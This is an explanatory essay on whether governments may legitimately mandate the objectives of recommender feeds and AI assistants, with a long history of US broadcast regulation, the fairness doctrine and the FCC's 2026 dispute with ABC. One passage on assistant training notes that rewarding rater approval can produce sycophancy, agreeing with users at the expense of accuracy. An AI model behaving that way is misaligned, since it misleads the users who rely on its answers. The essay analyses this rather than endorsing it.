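# Can regulators legitimately mandate what AI products optimize for?

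## What it means to mandate an objective

To make a social media feed or an AI assistant, engineers pick a quantity, such as predicted clicks or user approval, and build or train the software to maximize it. That quantity is the system's objective. Until recently, companies chose it with little interference, but legislators in the United States, Europe and China now want to influence the choice. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* reports nearly a hundred American state and federal bills on algorithmic systems since 2023.

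Governments have given media companies broadly similar orders before. Since 1927, American broadcasters have held their licences on condition that they serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". People decide a station's schedule, but a recommender system, the software that selects and ranks items for each user, computes its ranking from numbers. A law could in principle set some of those numbers. Whether a government may do so, and whether it would do any good, depends a lot on which numbers they are.

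### How a feed gets its order

When a user opens a feed, the recommender system first collects candidates, the posts that could appear. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) reports more than a thousand per person. Platforms also filter out posts that break their rules, some before ranking and some after.

Machine learning models then estimate how likely this particular user is to do various things with each post. Engineers write the chance of a like as p(like) and the chance of a comment as p(comment), notation that Meta also used before the judge who wrote the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Actions of this sort, along with watch time and return visits, go by the name of engagement. In the last step the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

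score = (weight₁ × p(like)) + (weight₂ × p(comment)) + …

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as putting posts with higher scores nearer the top, though the full version often has hundreds of extra terms.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X, formerly Twitter, added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through that code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are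 so rare that their probability needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. X also adjusts the sum afterwards. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score.

An invented example with two posts shows the effect of the weights. The last column is the predicted chance that the user would call the post worthwhile if surveyed.

| | p(like) | p(comment) | p(worthwhile) |
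|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Suppose the platform puts a weight of 1 on likes and 15 on comments. Post A scores 0.05 + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65, and post B scores 0.08 + (15 × 0.01) = 0.23. A ranks well ahead, almost entirely because of its comments. Now a legislature orders platforms to "take account of" user value, and the platform adds the third column with a weight of 1. A still leads, 0.85 to 0.83. The platform has complied, but the user sees the same order. With a weight of 2, B leads, 1.43 to 1.05.

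The two posts switch order at a weight of 1.05, where 0.65 + 0.20w equals 0.23 + 0.60w. That figure would be different for another pair of posts, so no legislature could write the right weight into a statute. But if nobody sets the weight, a duty to consider user value may have no effect.

Weights also change. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* summarized Twitter's 2023 figures, in which a reply counted 54 times as much as a like; by August 2026 it counted ten times as much. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who follows the public code, lists five successive values for the "not interested" weight, which went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter stored the formula outside the main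 code because the weights change.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "maximize", a word that appears in bills as though it had only one. A company can have topline targets, such as daily active users. It can set teams a goal over six to twelve months, measured against a holdout group of users who did not get the new features. It can decide whether to launch a feature based on a one- or two-week test. And it can put a quantity into the ranking formula. A law that covers only one of these leaves the company free to choose what it maximizes in the other three. For example, a platform could add user value to the formula while still rewarding its engineers for raising daily use, and over a few rounds of launches the weights would probably drift back towards whatever raises daily use.

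All these quantities are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a goal nobody can measure directly. Engagement looks like a poor one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. Survey answers come closer to the goal, but they are noisy. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2, and several workshop participants said users rarely give anything below a 4 on a five-point scale. In practice, the 0.60 for post B would be a rough guess.

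### How an assistant gets its objectives

A conversational AI assistant, such as a chatbot, has no comparable formula. Its developer trains a large language model to predict text, then trains it further on ratings. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. Other AI models, working from written principles, can replace many of the human raters, and automatic checks can grade answers in mathematics or code.

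At this stage the objective is predicted approval, which is also a proxy. If raters like flattery, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Developers also write instructions in plain language. A behaviour specification is a long document that describes how the assistant should act, and the developer uses it to shape training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before each conversation. Changing it takes minutes and requires no retraining.

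This is awkward for a regulator, because officials could read or even dictate a specification or a system prompt, but an assistant can depart from both. The ratings influence behaviour more strongly, but they consist of an enormous number of separate judgements, none of which corresponds to the weight of 15 on comments.

### Six kinds of mandate

Laws can try to change what a product optimizes for by regulating different parts of it. Posts A and B illustrate the differences.

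| Kind of mandate | What the law demands | Effect on posts A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding an input | The platform may not use certain data, such as a minor's viewing history | The platform cannot predict from past behaviour and must order the posts some other way, such as by date |
| Forbidding an objective | The platform may not rank by a named quantity, such as predicted comments | The weight of 15 becomes 0, and B leads by 0.08 to 0.05 |
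| Requiring a goal | The platform must rank for a named end, such as user value | B leads if the weight on "worthwhile" exceeds 1.05 |
| Requiring risk assessment | The platform must look for harms and respond to them | A leads until the platform finds a harm and chooses new weights as the remedy |
| Requiring user choice | The platform must offer another feed or setting | B leads for some users who switch, and A for everyone else |
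| Requiring carriage | The platform must carry other people's speech | Post C, which the platform would have removed, stays up |

In September 2026, California banned personalized feeds for under-16s (Stanciuc, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, 2026). The ban forbids these feeds from using an input, data about the individual user, to order posts. Under a ban like this, officials don't have to define user value, but users lose personalization that they like. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a set of proposals from an expert group, describes choosing between today's default feeds and non-personalized ones as a false choice.

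In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook voluntarily stopped boosting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. If a law forbade that objective, a platform could switch to another measure of engagement, and the results may be different but no better. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observes that people tend to end intense sessions sooner, so platforms that maximize watching time favor less intense material. A ban on counting comments might therefore produce a calmer feed that people find just as hard to stop using.

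The clearest attempt to require a goal is the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), which Senator Sue Rezin introduced in February 2026. The bill closely follows the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). Platforms would have to set any feed that uses personal data, by default, "to maximize one or more long-term user value metrics". Long-term user value means outcomes that fit users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Platforms would also have to test every design change against a holdout group for at least 12 months and pay for a yearly independent audit.

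That is much easier to check than "take account of". But the platform picks the metrics, and the public would learn the weights only in four groups by importance. In a system like X's, with about sixty weights, doubling one could easily leave it in the same group, yet a change from 1 to 2 decides which of posts A and B ranks higher. Senator Rezin has also tried the other approach, helping to word a separate bill that would stop platforms from using a minor's viewing history to build a feed, as IPM Newsroom's *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* describes.

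The European Union relies mainly on risk assessment, which leaves the first choice of remedy to the platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) links engagement-based design to several of the risks at issue, including illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and overuse by minors.

Both American parties have proposed bills to give users more choice. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act of 2021 would have made platforms offer a feed that used no user-specific data except what users had supplied for that purpose. An Alabama bill, which Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) welcomed, would make platforms honour users' stated preferences about what to show and what to block. But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touch such controls. Cunningham and colleagues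 also cite an internal Meta document on hiding like counts. When users had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did; when it was on by default, 35% left it on. A law that sets the default therefore affects far more users than one that only requires an optional setting.

Duties to carry particular content are much older than feeds. Florida, for instance, once gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. Such a duty can override a publisher's choice of what to run without changing any ranking formula.

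Critics divide the bills differently. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025), a paper for the free-market R Street Institute, sorts them into rules on design, liability for what algorithms recommend, and transparency. Liability and transparency laws make some objectives expensive or embarrassing without specifying which objective a company must pursue.

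### The constitutional tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains governments, not companies, and it covers orders to speak as well as to keep quiet. A court first decides whether a law affects expression at all. A newspaper's choice of what to include, exclude and emphasize is protected editorial discretion, but in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court left open whether this protection extends to a feed that responds solely to users' behaviour.

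If the law does burden speech, courts next ask whether it depends on what the speech says. A law that does is content-based and normally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary. A rule to show more local news is content-based, while a rule to rank posts by what users call worthwhile, whatever the topic, has a fair claim to neutrality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute seems to have had this distinction in mind when it described optimization as separate from content moderation and content-based rules.

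Challengers can attack a law as a whole, in a facial challenge, or as it applies to one party, in an as-applied challenge. To win a facial challenge on free-speech grounds, they must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An as-applied challenge depends on the facts of that party's product, so a court can reject a facial challenge and still block enforcement against a single company. Many rulings on feeds are on requests for a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement while the case continues. At that stage the judge decides only whether the challenger is likely to win.

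Section 230 is a separate obstacle, and Congress can change it. This 1996 statute bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, protects good-faith decisions to remove material, and overrides state laws that conflict with it. It matters most for liability bills. Courts disagree about whether it also covers a platform's own recommendations. An AI assistant composes its replies, so its developer probably has a weaker claim to protection. Under the Illinois bill, courts may not interpret its provisions in a way that conflicts with Section 230 or the First Amendment, but they would still have to decide whether a conflict exists.

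### Legitimacy and the four questions

A mandate can be upheld in court and still be open to abuse, so legitimacy requires more than surviving a legal challenge. The body imposing the duty must have lawful authority to impose it. The duty must respect the speech rights of companies and users. It must not favour the people in office, which is a danger wherever officials judge what counts as quality or balance in political material. It must also be specific enough that a company can comply and an outsider can check whether it has.

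American law already enforces a minimum version of that last condition. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the test that a statute is too vague if it is "so indefinite as to allow arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement", although "perfect clarity is not required". Meeting these conditions doesn't make a mandate wise. An order to give "worthwhile" a weight of 1 could meet all of them and still leave post A on top.

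Four questions make it possible to compare a radio licence with a chatbot law:

1. What justified the duty?
2. How exactly could lawmakers state it, and how could anyone check compliance?
3. Did it change what the public received?
4. Did it survive in court?

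## Broadcast licences and the public interest standard, 1927 to 2026

### Why Congress licensed radio

Congress took close control of radio because stations were drowning one another out. A 1912 statute required the Secretary of Commerce to license almost anyone who applied, and in 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that the secretary could not make a station keep to its frequency. About 200 new stations went on the air within months. Older stations raised their power or moved to frequencies they preferred, and in some cities listeners could hear little but overlapping voices and whistles.

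The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission and limited broadcasting licences to three years. A licence let a station use a frequency but not own it, and the commission could grant or renew one only if doing so would serve the public interest, convenience or necessity. The Communications Act of 1934 kept this standard and transferred the commission's work to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

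Congress borrowed the phrase from railway and utility law, where officials could use traffic and prices to help judge whether a town needed a second railway line or gas company. Radio had no similar measures, and neither act defined the phrase. Leaving it undefined let the commission adapt to a technology that was changing every year. It also let Congress avoid listing worthy programmes, which would have been hard to reconcile with another clause of the 1927 act that forbade the commission to censor.

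In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission said that a station should offer a well-rounded schedule for all substantial groups of listeners, with classical and light music, religion, education, news, weather and market reports. This was a required goal with no metric, so a station owner could not tell from it how much religious programming, for example, was enough.

The wording has barely changed since, but the renewal procedure has. ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a brief in the television network's lawsuit against the FCC, sets out the current rules. Television licences ordinarily run for eight years. Since 1996 the FCC has had to renew a licence if, during its term, the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and committed no smaller violations that together showed a pattern of abuse.

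### The scarcity argument and Coase's objection

A government can prevent interference just by deciding who transmits where. Considering what a station broadcasts goes further and needs a justification that would not apply equally to newspapers. One such justification, the scarcity argument, is that there are fewer frequencies than people who want them, so the government has to turn some applicants away and may then require licensees to serve the public it has shut out.

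The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The case concerned FCC rules on contracts between networks and local stations. The rules were meant to loosen the networks' hold over the stations, and they forced NBC to sell one of its two networks, which the buyer renamed ABC. *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (Kane, 2026), a filing for the technology think tank ITIF, quotes the two main steps in the Court's opinion. The first is that the FCC needs some other basis for choosing between applicants who are equally sound in finances and engineering. The second is that refusing a licence does not violate the applicant's freedom of speech, because "radio inherently is not available to all". Kane reads the decision as approval for regulating content. Later courts used it that way, although the rules at issue left the choice of programmes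 to the stations.

"The Federal Communications Commission", a 1959 article by the economist Ronald Coase, disputed the premise that officials must choose who gets frequencies because frequencies are scarce. Land, labour and newsprint are scarce too, but officials don't have to choose who gets them. Coase blamed the chaos of 1926 on the lack of property rights in frequencies, which left broadcasters unable to stop their neighbours from using the same ones. He proposed that the government define these rights, sell them, and let the owners trade them. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. Congress authorized spectrum auctions in 1993, and they have since become routine.

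The auctions undermine the first step of the argument in *NBC*, since a sale chooses between equal applicants without anyone examining their programmes. Kane adds that the FCC has also allocated licences by lottery and left some bands open to unlicensed devices. ITIF's *Comments to the FCC Regarding Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations* concludes that the argument was invalid from the start, because interference calls for coordination, which does not have to involve content.

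Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, also argues from history. In November 1926 a court in Cook County, Illinois, protected an established station from a newcomer on its frequency because the older station had been there first. Hazlett argues that judges were on their way to creating ordinary property rights in frequencies, and that Congress intervened partly for that reason. The intervention protected established broadcasters from competitors and gave politicians influence over broadcasters. His account of the motives is plausible, though a single local ruling is weak evidence of where the courts were heading.

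### What the commissions did with the power

In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence of KFKB, a station in Milford, Kansas, owned by John Brinkley. Brinkley had grown rich by implanting goat glands in men to restore their virility. On the air he read out letters from sick listeners and prescribed medicines by number, and the pharmacists who sold them paid him a share. He appealed, calling the refusal censorship. In 1931 the appeals court in Washington disagreed, because censorship means screening material before broadcast and the commission had only considered the station's past conduct.

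That distinction gave the regulator wide discretion. It could not forbid a broadcast, but it could count the broadcast against the station when deciding whether to renew its licence. The public could still hear Brinkley, who moved to a much more powerful transmitter just across the Mexican border.

In the next case, Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used the station KGEF to accuse local officials of corruption, sometimes with good reason, and to attack Catholics and Jews. The commission refused to renew the licence in November 1931, and the same appeals court agreed a year later. In June 1931 the Supreme Court had held, in *Near v. Minnesota*, that a state could not shut down a newspaper that made scandalous accusations against officials, so Shuler would have been able to keep publishing if he had run a newspaper instead of a station.

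In 1946 the FCC tried to say more precisely what it expected of stations, in a report known as the Blue Book. The report compared the promises in stations' applications with what they broadcast. It listed four factors the FCC would consider when deciding whether to renew a licence: unsponsored programmes, local live programmes, discussion of public issues, and restraint in advertising. Broadcasters denounced the report as an attack on free speech, and the FCC never refused to renew a station's licence for failing its tests.

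In the 1970s, FCC staff had to refer a television licence renewal to the commissioners if the station's schedule had less than 5% local programmes, less than 5% news and public affairs, or less than 10% non-entertainment programmes. For a station on the air 18 hours a day, 5% is a little over six hours a week, which anyone could check with a programme guide. But hours are a poor proxy for service, and a station could fill them with cheap programmes at dawn on Sunday. The FCC dropped the television guidelines in 1984. Stations now publish a quarterly list of programmes about local issues and, except for children's television, have no minimum to meet.

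The standard helped viewers most in Jackson, Mississippi. WLBT, the local NBC station, served an area that was more than 40% Black. It promoted segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the screen. When the picture cut out during a network interview with Thurgood Marshall, the station blamed cable trouble. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local Black residents asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's licence. The FCC replied that they had no right to be heard, because at the time only people with an economic stake or a complaint about signal interference could contest a licence.

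The appeals court reversed that ruling in 1966 and gave viewers the right to take part. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence anyway, so in 1969 the court threw out the renewal. A nonprofit group took over the Jackson station in 1971, but only because citizens had sued the FCC twice. The group soon hired a Black general manager. The licence did not reach a permanent new owner until about 1980.

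### Few refusals, long waits

Historians of broadcasting count roughly 140 stations whose licences the FCC revoked or refused to renew between 1934 and 1978, about three a year. The rate rose to around seven a year in the 1970s, when more than 8,000 stations held three-year licences and the FCC must have handled over 2,500 renewals annually. So perhaps one renewal in 400 ended with the station losing its licence. This was usually because the owner had lied to the FCC, run a fraud or broken technical rules, and very few stations lost a licence over their programmes.

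The power matters more than these figures suggest, because a television station without a licence is worth little more than its buildings and equipment. A small chance of losing the licence can influence an owner more than the certainty of a fine. The process itself is also a burden. *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny* (Szóka and Cohn, 2026), a filing that supports ABC's renewals, describes the case of Leflore Broadcasting. The FCC told Leflore to apply for renewal early in 1972, sent the case to a hearing in 1974, and decided it in 1977. The last appeal ended in 1980. Leflore could keep broadcasting during those eight years, but it did not know how long it would be allowed to continue.

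On 15 September 1972, as the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon told aides that the paper was "going to have damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, rival groups had applied for the licences of the *Post*'s two Florida stations, and some of the applicants had ties to Nixon. At that time a challenger could apply for an existing station's frequency, and investors knew that a station could lose its licence this way because the FCC had recently taken one from a Boston television station's owner and given it to a competitor. The *Post* kept both stations, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal bill at over a million dollars.

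The Nixon White House also put pressure on the networks directly. In *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) quotes officials who reported that "ABC will do anything we want". People in the industry called this kind of influence "regulation by raised eyebrow". Courts can't review it because there is no order, and historians can't measure it by counting licence refusals.

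Inserra finds the same method under both parties. In 2004 Democratic members of Congress urged the FCC to investigate Sinclair, a station group that planned to show a film attacking the presidential candidate John Kerry. The Republican chairman declined to block it but warned that the FCC could investigate afterwards, and Sinclair did not show the whole film. In 2011 a Democratic-led FCC approved Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal after obtaining promises that included more local news and Spanish-language programmes.

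### The FCC under Brendan Carr

Szóka and Cohn recall that in 2019 Brendan Carr denied that the FCC had a "roving mandate to police speech in the name of the 'public interest'". After becoming chairman in January 2025, he set out to revive enforcement of the public interest standard.

Some of the first moves concerned the FCC's news distortion policy, which it derived from the public interest standard and which bars stations from deliberately falsifying the news. The FCC traditionally demanded outside evidence, such as proof that a manager had ordered a false report, so that it would not have to judge the journalism itself. The Center for American Rights, a conservative group, had complained that ABC's moderators favoured Kamala Harris in the 2024 debate with Donald Trump. FCC staff dismissed the complaint on 16 January 2025 and reinstated it six days later, under Carr. It was still pending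 in August 2026, according to ABC's brief. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, wrote that "the process is the punishment".

Carr also revived a complaint about how CBS's *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Harris. CBS's parent, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with the studio Skydance. Inserra recounts that Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's private lawsuit over the interview, and that Skydance promised an ombudsman to look into complaints of bias at CBS News. In approving the deal, the FCC declared that the public interest lies in reporting that is "fair, unbiased, and fact-based". The FCC would have had great difficulty defending a rule in those words. But a company that offers a condition to get a merger approved is unlikely to challenge it afterwards, so merger conditions can go well beyond what a court would let the FCC order.

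In September 2025 the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on ABC about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". ABC's complaint (2026) quotes the rest of the threat, that there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead" if they did not act. The FCC issued no order, but according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, ABC's owner, Disney, temporarily suspended the show after Carr accused Kimmel of a "concerted effort to lie to the American people".

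#### Equal time

The equal time rule is much more exact than the public interest standard, and it has been law since 1927. A station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must give opponents for the same office an equal opportunity if they ask. Congress later exempted genuine news programmes, including news interviews. The rule does not apply to YouTube.

The exemption from the equal-time rule depends on what counts as a news interview. In 2002 the FCC ruled that ABC's daytime talk show *The View* qualified. In February 2026, after *The View* had interviewed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, the FCC questioned ABC's Houston station about the interview. The following month it ordered ABC to request a new ruling on whether the show is exempt. In its brief, ABC calls the order unprecedented and contrasts it with the treatment of radio, where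 conservative hosts have a strong presence and the same rule applies.

In June, Carr still had the programme under investigation (Shepardson, 2026, *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*). By then broadcasters had started to avoid candidates. Stephen Colbert could not broadcast an interview with Talarico on CBS, so he put it on YouTube. Inserra reports that it got 5.3 million views there in under 48 hours, about double the show's average television audience. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists similar decisions at ABC, where Kimmel's interview with Talarico also went to YouTube and *The View* stopped inviting candidates in the months before the election.

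Kane had predicted this incentive. Some elections have dozens of qualified candidates, and a station can avoid owing time to any of them by inviting none. Voters then hear from fewer candidates, although the rule was meant to let them hear from more. Kane also argues that the rule is unconstitutional. It is content-based, because officials have to examine a programme's content to know whether the duty applies, and without the scarcity argument it would face strict scrutiny.

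#### The ABC licences

On 27 April 2026 Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days. Their licences expire between 2028 and 2031. Apart from an order to another broadcaster the day before, the FCC had not demanded an early renewal since Leflore.

The FCC's official reason for the review was an investigation into whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated in employment. ABC replied that it had already answered more than 600 requests in that investigation and handed over 12,900 pages. The FCC also said the review would let it decide whether the stations had served the public interest. In July, after ABC declined to broadcast a prime-time address by Trump, Carr promised to take the refusal into account.

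To revoke a licence during its term, the FCC has to hold a hearing and prove a case, usually that the station broke rules willfully or repeatedly. Szóka and Cohn argue that requiring early renewal would evade this burden, because the station would have to show that it deserves to keep its licence. They also note that in earlier cases, such as one in 1958, the FCC assured owners that their current licences would stay in force until they expired. Even a successful application would not have helped ABC quickly, because the law forbids the FCC to grant a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires. The New York station's licence runs to June 2031, so its owner could have waited five years for approval.

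ABC sued in August, relying partly on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade, but may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression" by coercing private companies. Courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the target perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Carr's remarks about Kimmel look coercive on every one of these factors. But *Vullo* helps only if someone sues, and a broadcaster that needs the regulator's goodwill has good reason to comply instead, as ABC did in 2025.

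The FCC argued that the trial court could not hear the case because Congress lets only the federal appeals courts review FCC orders (Shridhar, 2026, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*). Carr said that Disney had sued "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). The FCC also told the court that an injunction would hamper its inquiry into discrimination (MediaPost, *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*). ABC's lawyer answered that the company was waiting with its "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*).

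On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington suspended the FCC's review of ABC's licences. AliKhan found that ABC would probably succeed in proving retaliation for protected speech, and called it "not a close case". The judge counted eleven occasions in two years on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. AliKhan also ruled that the harm had already begun, because early renewal proceedings that put the stations' existence at stake could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) also quotes AliKhan as accepting that the FCC "may enforce the law in the manner it sees fit", provided it does not punish speech.

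The injunction is preliminary, and Butts (2026) reported on 30 November in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* that the FCC will appeal. The ruling restrains the agency but leaves the public interest standard in place. The FCC's leaders stated their motives publicly, and a judge might have had much less evidence to cite if the chairman had been more discreet.

### Should the standard survive?

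Harold Feld, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, is among the best-known defenders of public interest regulation in communications. The case for the standard rests on the exclusive right that a licence grants. The government gives one company a frequency and will prosecute anyone else who transmits on it. Early licensees paid the government nothing for this. On this view, a public duty is a fair condition of an exclusive right, and would be even if frequencies were plentiful. Auctions don't defeat this argument, because they decide who gets a frequency but leave the terms open. A city can sell land on condition that the buyer keeps a footpath open, and bidders will offer less.

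Defenders can point to Jackson as well. Black viewers there could not buy a television station, and no competitor was going to serve them. A precise rule might not have helped them, because WLBT could have met a quota of local programmes while keeping Black people out of every one. The standard's open wording let a court recognize a failure that nobody had listed in advance. On this view, Carr's conduct abuses the standard, and the remedy is to enforce the ban on censorship that Congress enacted alongside it.

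Kane answers the bargain argument by saying that the government may not demand silence or speech in return for a benefit. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court refused to let officials withhold trademark registration from names they considered disparaging. Kane also finds the policy inconsistent, because mobile phone companies hold spectrum licences under the same statute, yet the FCC does not supervise what people read on their phones. And broadcasting is less scarce now than newspapers were in 1791, when a typical reader had one or two and the First Amendment protected them fully.

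ITIF also argues from the text that the section of the 1934 act on granting licences requires the FCC to serve the public interest but places no continuing duty on the station. This reading fits that section, but it fits renewals less well. The 1996 amendment requires the FCC to consider whether "the station has served the public interest", which is hard to read as a question about the FCC's own behaviour.

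Inserra would go further than a narrower definition and stop the government from deciding who may use spectrum and on what terms. Owners would hold frequencies as property, and courts would settle interference disputes. Broadcasters would then have the same freedom as newspapers, including the freedom to do what WLBT did.

The critics' best evidence is the timing of the 2026 ruling. The ban on censorship eventually protected a company rich enough to fight the FCC's order in court. But Judge AliKhan ruled seven months after the order and three weeks after the election, and by then *The View* had gone through the campaign without having the candidates on the show.

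## The fairness doctrine, from Red Lion to repeal

The equal time rule covers only candidates. The FCC had a broader policy for public issues in general, the fairness doctrine, which it set out in a 1949 report and enforced until 1987. No other American rule has gone as far in requiring private media companies to produce balanced coverage.

### Two duties and two rules

Every station had to give reasonable time to controversial issues of public importance, and a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on the issues it covered. Contrasting views did not have to get equal time and could air in a different programme, because the FCC judged a station's output as a whole. The station chose the issues, the speakers and the format, but it had to find an opponent if none came forward. From 1963, a station that had sold time to one side of an issue and had not covered the other side elsewhere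 could not refuse a suitable reply just because nobody would pay for it.

The FCC derived all this from the public interest standard, which it had read very differently in 1940, when it told stations not to broadcast editorials. When Congress exempted news programmes from equal time in 1959, it added that stations must still allow "the discussion of conflicting views" on public issues. Lawyers argued for the next 27 years over whether that clause made the doctrine law or only acknowledged it.

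In 1967 the FCC turned two parts of the doctrine into specific rules, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) quotes in full. The personal attack rule applied when someone attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue. Within a week, the station had to tell the target when the attack had aired, send a tape, script or summary, and offer time to reply. Newscasts, news interviews and attacks between rival campaigns were exempt. Under the political editorial rule, a station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to notify the other candidates and offer them a chance to reply.

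Under the general doctrine, a station could explain the other side itself or pick someone to do so. The 1967 rules removed that choice by requiring the station to let the person attacked, or the candidate's side, answer.

### How a complaint worked

The FCC did not monitor broadcasts and relied on complaints, which went through several steps:

1. A viewer or listener complained to the station. Many disputes ended here, with an offer of time or a refusal that nobody pursued.
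2. The complainant then wrote to the FCC, naming the issue and the programmes, and giving grounds for believing that the station had not covered the other side elsewhere in its schedule.
3. FCC staff dismissed complaints that lacked this evidence and sent the rest to the station for a response.
4. Staff decided whether the station had acted reasonably, which left room for choices they would not have made themselves.
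5. If the station had acted unreasonably, the FCC usually ordered it to broadcast more of the missing view. It could also count the violation against the station at renewal.

The second step eliminated most complaints, because it is hard to prove that something never aired. In the 1973 fiscal year the FCC received about 2,400 fairness complaints and sent 94 of them to stations. Over 1973 and 1974 it received roughly 4,300 complaints and ruled against the station in about 20 (fewer than one in 200).

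Almost all the successful complaints were about a station's failure to air contrasting views. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) identified only one case in which the commission had found that a station breached its duty to cover an issue at all. In that case, a radio station in the West Virginia coalfields had ignored strip mining, and Patsy Mink, a member of Congress, had offered it a tape on the subject.

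### The Red Lion case

On 27 November 1964, three weeks after Barry Goldwater lost the presidential election, the radio station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written *Goldwater: Extremist on the Right*. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making a false charge against an official, and that Cook had then defended the accused spy Alger Hiss and written the book to "smear and destroy" Goldwater.

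Cook asked for free time to reply, but the station's owner offered to sell him 15 minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid (Hazlett and Sosa, *"Chilling" the Internet?*, 1998). The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time whether or not he paid. At oral argument, counsel reminded the U.S. Supreme Court that the FCC had treated truth and good faith as immaterial, so nobody had to decide whether Hargis had told the truth.

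The Court heard the case together with news directors' challenge to the 1967 rules, which an appeals court had struck down. In June 1969 it upheld both the order and the rules, 8–0. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, first found that the FCC had authority for the doctrine, because the public interest standard was broad enough to support it and Congress had approved it in 1959.

White then applied the scarcity argument to free speech. He reasoned that applicants who get a licence have no better constitutional claim to speak than those who don't, so the government could have made them all share, with each broadcasting for part of the day or week. Requiring a station to air an occasional reply is a milder form of sharing. White concluded that the right of "the viewers and listeners" was "paramount", ahead of the broadcasters' right to choose what to air.

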